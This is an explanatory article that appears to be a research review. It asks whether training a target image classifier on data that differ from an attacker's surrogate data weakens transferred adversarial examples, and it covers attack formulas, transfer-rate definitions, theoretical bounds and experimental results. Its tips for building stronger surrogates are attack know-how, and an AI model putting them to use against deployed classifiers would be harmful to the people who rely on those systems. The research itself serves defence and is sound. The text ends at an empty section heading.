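# Distribution shift between datasets as a defence against adversarial transfer

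## What is a transfer attack, and in what ways can two datasets differ?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The usual methods for finding the right alteration need the model's weights, which the owner of a commercial or medical system rarely publishes. A transfer attack doesn't need those weights. The attacker trains their own model, the surrogate, makes adversarial examples that fool it, and submits them to the model they want to fool, the target. Many of these examples also fool the target, because models that learn the same task tend to share mistakes. If they share mistakes partly because their training data is similar, a defender might weaken the attack by training on data unlike the attacker's.

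### How attackers make adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures look the same. The change came from a formula, the fast gradient sign method:

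x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss. The formula uses only this direction and moves every value by the same small amount ε.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the method shifts the output by εmn. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε = 0.007 shifts the output by about 21 times the average weight.

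Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

If a step moves the image outside the permitted region, the projection Π moves it back in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

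That holds for the model whose gradients the attacker uses, but not for transfer to other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark with the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The single-step method fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and an iterated version fooled it on 99.6%. On a different network, VGG-16, the order reversed, with the single step succeeding on 54.6% of images and the iterated attack on 36.5%. Much of the later work on transfer tries to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

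The perturbation budget defines the permitted region by limiting the size of the attacker's change, as measured by a norm. An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single value. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares. In the 32 × 32 colour image, with values between 0 and 1, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 1 allows only the second.

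### The attack step by step, and who can carry it out

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) simulated a typical transfer attack on a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

1. The attacker collects labelled images for the task. In the simulation the attacker had about 39,000 photographs, and the target's developers had about as many from other patients.
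2. The attacker trains a surrogate on them, choosing an architecture that may or may not match the target's.
3. For each image that the target should misread, the attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and applies one of the two formulas above.
4. The attacker submits the altered images to the target, with no access to its weights and no trial runs.

This attacker relies only on transfer. A white-box attacker is much stronger, since they know the target's weights and any defence it uses, and can take gradients from the target itself. Many attackers fall between the two, with partial knowledge of the target. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, described the transfer attacker as someone who knows the target's training set and roughly its architecture. Keeping the training data private denies the attacker part of that knowledge.

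Query-based attackers send inputs to the target and observe its outputs. Some see confidence scores and use them to estimate the gradient, while others see only the final label and search along the boundary where it changes. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use no surrogate, so a difference in training data does not hinder them. Queries can also support a transfer attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained their surrogate on images labelled by the target.

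Attacks can also be untargeted, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, or targeted, which succeed only if it gives a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. ("Targeted" refers to the chosen label, not to the "target", the model under attack.) The two are the same for a model with only two labels, since there is only one wrong label to choose. Targeted examples tend to transfer less well, and the results depend heavily on the method. Across nine attacks that Wang and colleagues compared, the share of examples that made VGG-16 give the chosen label ranged from 6.2% to 80.5%.

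An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the target's defence, while an ordinary attack ignores it. For example, if the target compresses its inputs, an adaptive attacker also trains the surrogate on compressed inputs. The strength of a study's evidence for a defence depends heavily on which kind of attack it used. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones, including 13 that one group of researchers defeated with adaptive attacks.

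### Six ways for training data to differ

A dataset is a finite sample from some distribution, which assigns a probability to every pair of input and label. Distribution shift means the surrogate's and target's data come from different distributions. Two datasets can come from the same distribution even if they have no images in common.

| Difference | Example | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|
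| Separate samples from one distribution | Two halves of one archive of retinal photographs, with no patient in both | No |
| Partly shared samples | Both sides use a public collection, and the defender adds private images | Only if the private images come from another distribution |
| Different collection sources | Digits from a standard collection, and digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | Yes |
| Different label sets | "Animal" for one model, "cat" and "dog" for the other | Yes, even if the pictures are identical |
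| Different domains | Holiday photographs and chest X-rays | Yes |
| Inputs transformed by the defender | The target compresses each image before classifying it | No, as far as the incoming images go |

Two datasets can contain different examples drawn from the same distribution. To isolate the effect of this difference, Bortsova and colleagues randomly split their archives into halves of nearly equal size, much as Szegedy and colleagues had split a collection of handwritten digits in 2013. Any loss of transfer between such halves comes from chance differences between the samples, not from a distribution shift.

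When two datasets partly overlap, the shared data can make up a different fraction of each. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, some on a single family of fakes, such as face swaps, and others on all four families. The training set of a surrogate trained on all four includes every fake used to train a face-swap detector, but those fakes are only a fraction of the surrogate's training set. Two detectors trained on different single families are a case of true shift, since a swapped face and a wholly synthetic one carry different traces.

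When the label sets differ, the surrogate may also have no label that corresponds to the target's. The attacker can still use the surrogate's gradient to push an image away from the label the surrogate gives it, and hope that the target's prediction changes as well.

Transforming the inputs is an unusual case because the transformation becomes part of the target. If T is the transformation, the target computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). The network f learns from data with an altered distribution, but adversarial examples also pass through T, and an attacker who finds out what T is can put a copy in front of the surrogate. Removing training examples or adding artificial ones produces a real shift in the data the target learns from, away from the attacker's data. It also moves the training data away from the inputs the target will receive in use, which may reduce its accuracy.

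Much of the published evidence involves none of these differences. Bortsova and colleagues noted in 2020 that most studies trained the surrogate and target models on exactly the same data.

### Measuring the distance between datasets

Testing whether a larger shift gives more protection requires a measure of the shift's size. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other.

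Suppose dataset A is {0, 2} and dataset B is {1, 5}. If we move 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, the points move an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If we move 0 to 5 and 2 to 1, they move an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The distance between the datasets is the smaller average, 2.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) gives this quantity some theoretical support. It proves that when a model moves from one distribution to another, its average robustness changes by no more than the conditional Wasserstein distance between them, a version that compares the data class by class. However, the theorem concerns a single model and doesn't limit how well attacks transfer between two models. The paper tests the theorem on ten artificial classes of normally distributed points, for which a closely related distance has an exact formula. Nobody knows the underlying distribution of real images, and the result also depends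 on how one measures the distance between two images. For example, a picture of a cat shifted slightly to the left can be far from the original when the two are compared pixel by pixel. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) used the earth mover's distance on real image collections, but only to rank them by closeness, and it studied a different kind of transfer, the reuse of trained models for new tasks.

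A cruder measure is to train a model on one dataset and test it on the other. The more accuracy it loses relative to a test on data like its training data, the further apart the datasets are. Papernot and colleagues report a similar comparison. A surrogate built up from 150 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached 81.20% accuracy on other MNIST images, and one built up from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad reached 67.00%. Part of the gap may come from the smaller starting set. Cross-testing has other weaknesses. The result can change when the training and test datasets are swapped, a dataset of hard images will appear far from every other dataset, and the method fails if the label sets do not match.

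Few transfer studies report a distance of either kind. Studies that use the same data, or random halves of it, have no shift to measure. Where there is a shift, researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on training data and robustness and found that some basic properties, such as how far apart the classes lie, have no standard measure on concrete datasets. Mamede and colleagues compared 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack, but in their main contrast they recorded training data only as shared or not shared. A yes-or-no variable can show that a difference matters, but not how large it has to be.

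### Why transfer rates from different studies do not compare

The transfer rate is, loosely, the share of adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate that also fool the target. Researchers disagree about which examples to count. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) count only those that fooled the surrogate. They call the result the fooling rate, although their glossary defines that term as the share of all images that the target misclassifies. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also requires that both models classified the original image correctly. It argues that without such conditions, the rate also reflects the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides the number of examples that fool both models by the total number of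 adversarial examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the target's error rate over all inputs and, for some comparisons, divides it by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target.

The formulas can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images that the surrogate had classified correctly, and 50 of them now fool the surrogate. The target misclassifies 30 of those 50 and 12 of the other 50. These errors include ten images, five in each group, that the target had already misclassified before they were altered. A white-box attack on the target would have produced 84 errors.

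| What the study counts | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adversarial examples that the target gets wrong | 42/100 | 42% | Wang and colleagues |
| Only images that the target first got right | 32/90 | 36% | Mamede and colleagues |
| Only examples that fooled the surrogate | 30/50 | 60% | Gu and colleagues |
| Only examples that fooled the surrogate, from images both models first got right | 25/45 | 56% | *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* |
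| Examples that fool both models, out of all | 30/100 | 30% | *Adversarial Machine Learning* |
| The target's error rate divided by the white-box rate | 42/84 | 50% | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* |
| Fall in the target's accuracy | 90% − 58% | 32 points | – |

The choice of rate matters particularly when the attacker's data are poor. A badly trained surrogate may yield few useful examples, and a rate calculated only over examples that fool the surrogate doesn't reflect this. A rate calculated over the images that the target originally classified correctly is more informative for a defender who wants to know how many attacks get through.

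Other studies report the drop in the target's overall performance. Bortsova and colleagues use the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture and training data, their attacks cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 on the retinal photographs. The share of fooled images cannot be calculated from that drop. Studies also use different terms. Papernot and colleagues use "success rate" for the surrogate (above 98.98% in their test on traffic signs) and "transferability" for the target (64.24% to 69.03%), whereas Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the target.

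Studies also differ in their budgets and attacks. Bortsova and colleagues allowed a change of about 2.6/255 in their main experiments, Mamede and colleagues 8/255 and Wang and colleagues 16/255, all under the L-infinity norm and expressed on a common scale. In the Wang benchmark, with the surrogate and budget fixed, replacing the basic iterated attack with a newer one called GRA raised the transfer rate from 36.5% to 84.6% on VGG-16, and from 7.5% to 46.3% on a vision transformer, a network of quite different design. A low transfer rate under a weak attack is therefore poor evidence for a defence, and the effect of training data is clearest within a single study that changes only the data.

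## Why would different training data weaken a transferred attack?

Researchers have explained transfer in two ways, one based on the patterns that models learn from their training data and the other on the directions in which their losses rise. Under both explanations, different training data can weaken an attack only if the difference changes what the target model learns.

### Models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features

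Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns they called non-robust features. A feature in their sense is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they defined three kinds, where E is the average over the data distribution:

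- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input.
- It is non-robust if it is useful but fails this stricter test.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since either kind lowers the loss. Both kinds come from the data distribution rather than a particular sample, so two models trained on separate samples from the same distribution are likely to learn the same features. When they do, an attacker who reverses a non-robust feature to fool the surrogate also reverses it for the target.

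To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, and gave each a new label by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". They then altered each image slightly until an ordinary model gave it the new label. Only this small perturbation connected the picture of a dog to the label "cat". A model trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained model. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

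Ilyas and colleagues used the same construction to test transfer. They made a mislabelled set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained model of that architecture. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through shared non-robust features, although five architectures are a small sample. The test varied only the architecture, so it doesn't show that data from different sources lead models to learn different features. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a model cannot learn the task from them.

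If this account is right, keeping training data secret does little by itself to protect a model, because private images from the attacker's distribution contain the same non-robust features as the attacker's own. The defender needs data in which those features are missing or correlate with different labels. They might collect such data elsewhere, strip the features out of an existing training set (as Ilyas and colleagues did), or add artificial examples with other features for the target model to rely on.

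### How gradients carry an attack from one model to another

Features are hard to list, but gradients are easy to compute. Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by about

ε · ‖∇L_target‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L_target‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient similarity. At 1 the surrogate's direction is as good as the target's own, at 0 the step does nothing to the target's loss, and below 0 it makes the target more sure of the correct answer.

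*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear approximation of this kind to identify three factors in transfer: the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variance of the surrogate's loss. The paper tests the theory on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. Targets with larger gradients were easier to fool, and attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's.

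Training data can affect the second and third factors. A complex surrogate has an irregular loss surface, with small peaks that depend on the particular sample it learned from. An attack may climb one of those peaks and stop there. A model with the same architecture but trained on another sample has peaks elsewhere, so the adversarial example fails. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better surrogates, because their loss surfaces are steadier. By contrast, a defender can reduce the size of the target's gradients without new data, by penalising large gradients during training.

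The attacker in these experiments ideally draws data from the same distribution as the target's developers. Like the transfer test of Ilyas and colleagues, the experiments compare models and do not show how a shift in the data affects alignment.

### Why the distance between datasets can mislead

A small example shows when a shift matters. Two classes of points in a plane are centred at +μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. The best classifier takes the sign of μ · x, and its gradient lies along μ everywhere.

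Suppose the surrogate's class means are ±(3, 1) and the target's are ±(3, −1). The cosine between their gradients is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1)/10 = 0.8. Moving an input one unit along the surrogate's gradient brings it 0.8 units closer to the target's boundary, so a transferred attack needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the budget of a direct one. For an input at one of the target's class means, the required budget is 3.95 instead of 3.16.

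Shifting all the target's data by (100, 0) moves the target's boundary but doesn't change the direction of its gradient, so the attack works exactly as well as before. The two datasets in the last row of the table are far closer together, yet the attack fails completely.

| Surrogate's class means | Target's class means | Distance between matching classes | Surrogate's accuracy on the target's data | Gradient cosine | Budget compared with a direct attack |
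|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±(3, 1) | ±(3, −1) | 2 | 99% | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| ±(3, 1) | (103, −1) and (97, 1) | 100 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| ±(1, 3) | ±(1, −3) | 6 | 1% | −0.8 | No budget is enough |

With means at ±(1, 3) and ±(1, −3), both models rely mainly on the second coordinate, but it has opposite meanings in the two datasets. Every step along the surrogate's gradient takes the input further from the target's boundary. (An attacker who had a few of the target's labelled examples would notice that the surrogate gets nearly all of them wrong, and could reverse the step.)

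Only a shift that changes what the model relies on affects the attack. Neither measure from the previous section, the Wasserstein distance or the loss of accuracy in a cross-test, reliably detects such shifts. In the middle row, the datasets are 100 apart and the surrogate is no more accurate than chance on the target's data, yet the attack works just as well if the attacker knows each input's correct label. A large distance can matter for deep networks, because their gradients vary with the input and may be of little use to the attacker far from the training data. But a large distance alone doesn't show that the target is safer.

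The Wasserstein theorem in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* doesn't explain why different training data would weaken a transferred attack, because it covers only one model and a transfer attack uses the same input on a second model. Even if the Wasserstein distance between the datasets were zero, the theorem would show only that one model is equally robust on both, not whether a second model has similar gradients.

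### The lower bound on transfer, term by term

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. Their main version covers targeted attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted it to untargeted attacks with an L2 budget of ε. With F for the surrogate and G for the target, it is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − a) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + a) − c_F(1 − a)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − a) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S)

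An attack counts as a transfer only if both models classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The terms have the following meanings:

- **1 − a** is the probability that the adversarial example fools the surrogate. An example that fails there cannot count as a transfer.
- **γ_F and γ_G** are the two models' error rates on unaltered inputs, which the definition excludes.
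- **c_F and c_G** are thresholds. They measure how far an attack must push an input along a model's own gradient before the label changes, with an allowance for curvature. The formula takes the smallest threshold over the data for the surrogate and the largest for the target, and it requires c_G to be below ε.
- **S** is the lowest gradient similarity over the data. The quantity √(2 − 2S) is the distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 that point along the two gradients. It is 0 if they coincide and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

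Smoothness enters the bound through the curvature allowance. A smooth model's gradient changes little as the input moves, so a gradient taken at the original image stays useful across the whole budget. Yang and colleagues measured smoothness by the fastest change in the gradient anywhere in the input space, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the curvature of the loss around the data. A smoother surrogate has a higher c_F, which raises the bound.

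Of all these quantities, S is the one that compares the two models directly. If different training data lower S, the bound falls.

### Why a lower bound cannot prove protection

A lower bound guarantees the attacker a minimum success rate. If the bound falls, that guarantee weakens, but the actual transfer rate can stay the same.

Suppose that ε = 1, both models classify every original input correctly, and every attack fools the surrogate. Let c_F = 0.9 and c_G = 0.2. The formula then guarantees a transfer rate of at least 87.5% for S = 1, 32% for S = 0.9 and 8% for S = 0.8. For S = 0.7 the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing. But if both models are linear, a step of length 1 along the surrogate's gradient moves the input a distance of S along the target's gradient. That distance is well above the threshold of 0.2 in all four cases, so every attack transfers.

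These numbers are favourable to the formula because they make the target much easier to fool than the surrogate. If the two models are identical, c_F cannot exceed c_G and the bound is never above zero, even though every example that fools one copy also fools the other. The bound is also negative whenever S is below 0.5, unless c_G is negative. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the lowest value over the data can only be smaller. The formula can help researchers choose what to measure, but it gives no usable guarantee for networks like these.

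A defender needs a ceiling instead. Yang and colleagues proved one for targeted attacks:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²]

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on unaltered data. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, B limits the length of the gradients, and β limits how fast they change. S_max is the highest gradient similarity over all possible inputs and labels.

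Alignment has a modest effect in this formula. Replacing identical gradients (S_max = 1) with gradients at right angles everywhere (S_max = 0) only reduces the factor after εB from 2 to 1.71. The ceiling holds only while the denominator is positive, which excludes large budgets and models with steep gradients, so a defender who relies on the ceiling must make the target smooth as well as different from the surrogate.

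Yang and colleagues use a drawing to explain why dissimilar gradients alone may not prevent transfer. It shows two jagged decision boundaries that run close together, although their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. An attack that crosses one boundary soon crosses the other. They also tested ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on the answer, on handwritten digits. A white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients to 0.0%, while an ensemble trained for both dissimilar gradients and smoothness kept 93.0%. This attack targeted whole ensembles and was not a transfer attack, but it shows that dissimilar gradients gave little protection by themselves.

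A bound from 2025 has the same limitation for a defender as the 2021 floor. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved that, with high probability over the attacker's choice of surrogates, and leaving out constants,

failure on targets ≤ failure on surrogates + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling error

Sharpness is how much a slight change to the adversarial example weakens the attack. In one version of the theorem, the discrepancy is the largest gap between an example's failure rates on the surrogates and on the targets, among examples that work well on the surrogates. A small discrepancy guarantees that the attack succeeds, but the attack can still succeed when the discrepancy is large.

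The discrepancy also compares models, not datasets. Zheng and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on the same images can still differ greatly because of their designs and training methods. The attacker cannot compute the discrepancy without access to the targets, and the theorem does not show how to calculate it from the distance between two training sets.

### What happens when the surrogate's data shift

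Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that a large enough distribution shift between two models' training data will probably make the models' gradients less similar. The linear example shows that this cannot be true of every shift. Theory doesn't settle the question, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

They tested it with data augmentation, which alters training examples as the model learns. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with four augmentation methods at five strengths each, then used projected gradient descent to attack normally trained targets. They repeated the work on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, starting from ResNet-50 models already trained on ImageNet. The table gives untargeted transfer rates at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for the weakest and strongest settings.

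| Change to the surrogate's training data | CIFAR-10, attack on ResNet-50 | ImageNette, attack on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 28.7% |
| Cutout: mask part of the image | 78.7% to 63.9% | 28.3% to 25.1% |
| Mixup: blend two images and their labels | 57.1% to 31.3% | 20.7% to 11.5% |
| CutMix: paste part of one image into another and mix the labels | 46.4% to 19.5% | 16.5% to 8.9% |
| Label smoothing: move some of the label's weight to other classes | 47.5% to 50.7% | 13.2% to 9.1% |

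Training the surrogate with strong CutMix, which mixed images with a probability of 0.9, cut the transfer rate to the ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 19.5%. This surrogate was more accurate on ordinary test images than the plain surrogate (95.93% compared with 94.40%), so poor accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

The size of the reduction depends partly on the choice of attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, strong CutMix lowered the transfer rate by 63 percentage points under projected gradient descent (from 92.8% to 29.4%) but by only 39 under AutoAttack (from 83.2% to 44.4%).

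Zhang and colleagues concluded that a shift in the labels may hurt gradient alignment more than a shift in the inputs. Cutout, which keeps the original labels, reduced gradient similarity least, while mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which alter the labels, reduced it much more. Label smoothing is the most informative case because it changes no images. It also made the surrogates smoother, which should have helped the attacker, but transfer still fell sharply. Mixup and CutMix mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so their results mix the effects of lower smoothness and lower gradient similarity.

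Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, which helps its attacks transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to the target's, which hinders them. A surrogate trained on slightly perturbed examples transfers better than an ordinary one. At 8/255, using one raised the attack success rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 87.8%. Surrogates trained with large perturbations transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues found that as the perturbations grow, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling. They attribute the fall to adversarial examples that lie away from natural images and so shift the training distribution.

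Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the transfer rate to ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 had a correlation of 0.84 with gradient similarity and 0.66 with smoothness. Together, the two accounted for 88.5% of the variation. Similarity mattered most at small budgets. Smoothness mattered more as the budget grew, because the attacker moves further from the point where the gradients were compared.

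Smoothness alone is a poor guide to how good a surrogate a model makes, which qualifies Demontis and colleagues' earlier conclusion that simpler models usually make better surrogates. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, generally produced better surrogates than direct penalties on the input gradient, although the penalties made smoother models. On ImageNette, the penalties generally produced better surrogates than SAM. The best surrogates usually combined SAM with one of the penalties. One such combination reached 98.6% against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at 8/255, with no change to the training data.

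### What happens when the target's data shift

A defender can shift only the target's training data, not the surrogate's. Zhang and colleagues also tested shifts in the target's data, using VGG-16 targets trained on augmented CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each target from three ResNet-18 surrogates: a plain one, one trained with the target's augmentation, and one trained with SAM and a gradient penalty. They state no budget for these untargeted attacks, so the success rates are best compared with each other.

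| Target's training | Cosine with plain surrogate | Transfer rate from plain surrogate | Cosine with matching surrogate | Transfer rate from matching surrogate | Transfer rate from SAM surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 76.3% | 0.140 | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 79.5% | 0.064 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 69.3% | 0.160 | 54.4% | 94.5% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 72.3% | 0.022 | 46.7% | 96.9% |

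These results count against the defence. Training a surrogate with CutMix greatly weakened its attacks, but a plain surrogate still fooled a target trained with CutMix 79.5% of the time. The plain surrogate also fooled the target trained with label smoothing 72.3% of the time, even though the average cosine was only 0.014, a tenth of the 0.141 measured for an ordinary VGG-16. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of similar magnitude, about 0.018.

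Gradient similarity helps to predict which surrogate will work best against a given target, but it is a poor guide to which target is safest. One likely reason is that a direct attack on an ordinary network needs only a very small perturbation. In the linear example, a cosine of 0.141 would make the necessary perturbation seven times larger, which may still be within the attacker's limit. The cosine also describes the gradients only at the starting point, while an iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step.

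Copying the target's training method often made the attack worse. When both the surrogate and the target were trained with Mixup, the cosine similarity rose from 0.038 to 0.160, but the transfer rate fell from 69.3% to 54.4%. Augmentation seems to harm a surrogate in ways that better alignment doesn't repair. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained is better off training a smoother surrogate on unaugmented data.

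Adversarial training was the exception. Against a target adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.05, attacks from the plain surrogate had a transfer rate of only 22.5%, while attacks from a surrogate trained the same way reached 69.6%. But adversarial training also makes a model harder to fool directly, so its benefit may not come from a difference in data.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the image-recognition services of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose training data they did not know. At 16/255, their plain ImageNette surrogate achieved untargeted success rates of 13.4% against Amazon, 53.8% against Baidu and 52.2% against Alibaba. A surrogate trained with CutMix did worse on all three (10.8%, 35.0% and 29.2%), and one trained with SAM and a gradient penalty did better (28.4%, 63.8% and 93.4%). The services differ from the surrogates in architecture and labels as well as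 data, so these rates don't isolate the effect of private data. Still, at least two of the services were vulnerable to many of the attacks even though their training data was unknown.

### Is augmentation a fair stand-in for a separate dataset?

Researchers can use augmentation to adjust the size of the shift while keeping the architecture and the original images fixed, whereas datasets from different sources usually differ in many ways at once.

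CutMix is otherwise a weak substitute for a different dataset. It builds every image from pieces of the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the surrogate still trains on the textures and objects that the target learned from. A separately collected dataset might lack some of these non-robust features or pair them with other classes. Augmentation cannot reproduce those differences, so it may understate the effect of new data.

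These experiments may also overstate how much different training data would weaken an attack. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing teach a model to spread its confidence over several classes, which directly changes the loss that the attacker tries to increase. Private data from a second hospital or photo archive would normally have one class label per image, so the large effect of label shift in these experiments is weak evidence about such data.

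Pretraining further complicates the comparison. Cutout left gradient similarity almost unchanged on ImageNette, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because masking a few pixels does not erase what the models had already learned from ImageNet.

In the study, the experiment closest to a comparison of separate datasets used vision transformers on ImageNet. One surrogate had trained on a larger collection and then on ImageNet with strong augmentation, while the other had trained from scratch with SAM. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, adversarial images from the first surrogate fooled six target networks 23.8% to 50.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% to 75.2% for the second, even though the first was the more accurate classifier. The extra data may have contributed to this gap, but the surrogates also differed in augmentation and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

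## Does transfer fall steadily as shared images and classes decrease?

Data augmentation only alters images that both models still share. Other researchers controlled how many images or classes the surrogate and target had in common. Using separate images can weaken a transferred attack considerably, but the effect doesn't grow steadily as the overlap falls, and on one dataset it was reversed.

### Training on separate halves of MNIST

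Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units.

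For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made one network misclassify it, then gave the altered image to the other two. These perturbations averaged about 0.06 in size (the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1). In a second round, they enlarged each perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction. The table shows the target's error rate over all the altered images.

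| Surrogate and target | Training images | Architecture | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Same half | Different | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | Same half | Different | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | Separate halves | Same | 5.9% | 43% |
| C to A | Separate halves | Same | 8.2% | 27% |
| B to C | Separate halves | Different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to B | Separate halves | Different | 8.2% | 50% |
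| Random noise | – | – | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

At the smaller size, few attacks transferred, whichever images the networks were trained on. An image that only just crosses one network's decision boundary seldom crosses another's, and the networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images anyway. At the larger size, attacks succeeded almost every time between networks trained on the same half of the data, but only 22% to 50% of the time between networks trained on different halves.

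A and C differ only in their data and random starting weights, so they give the cleanest comparison. Szegedy and colleagues didn't train a second copy of A on the same half, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the starting weights. But attacks transferred almost completely between A and B, which differed in both architecture and starting weights, so most of the drop between A and C probably comes from the data.

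Even so, every attack across the halves did far better than random noise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates why with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. The models learn similar weights, so similar perturbations fool them both.

### Varying shared images and shared classes separately

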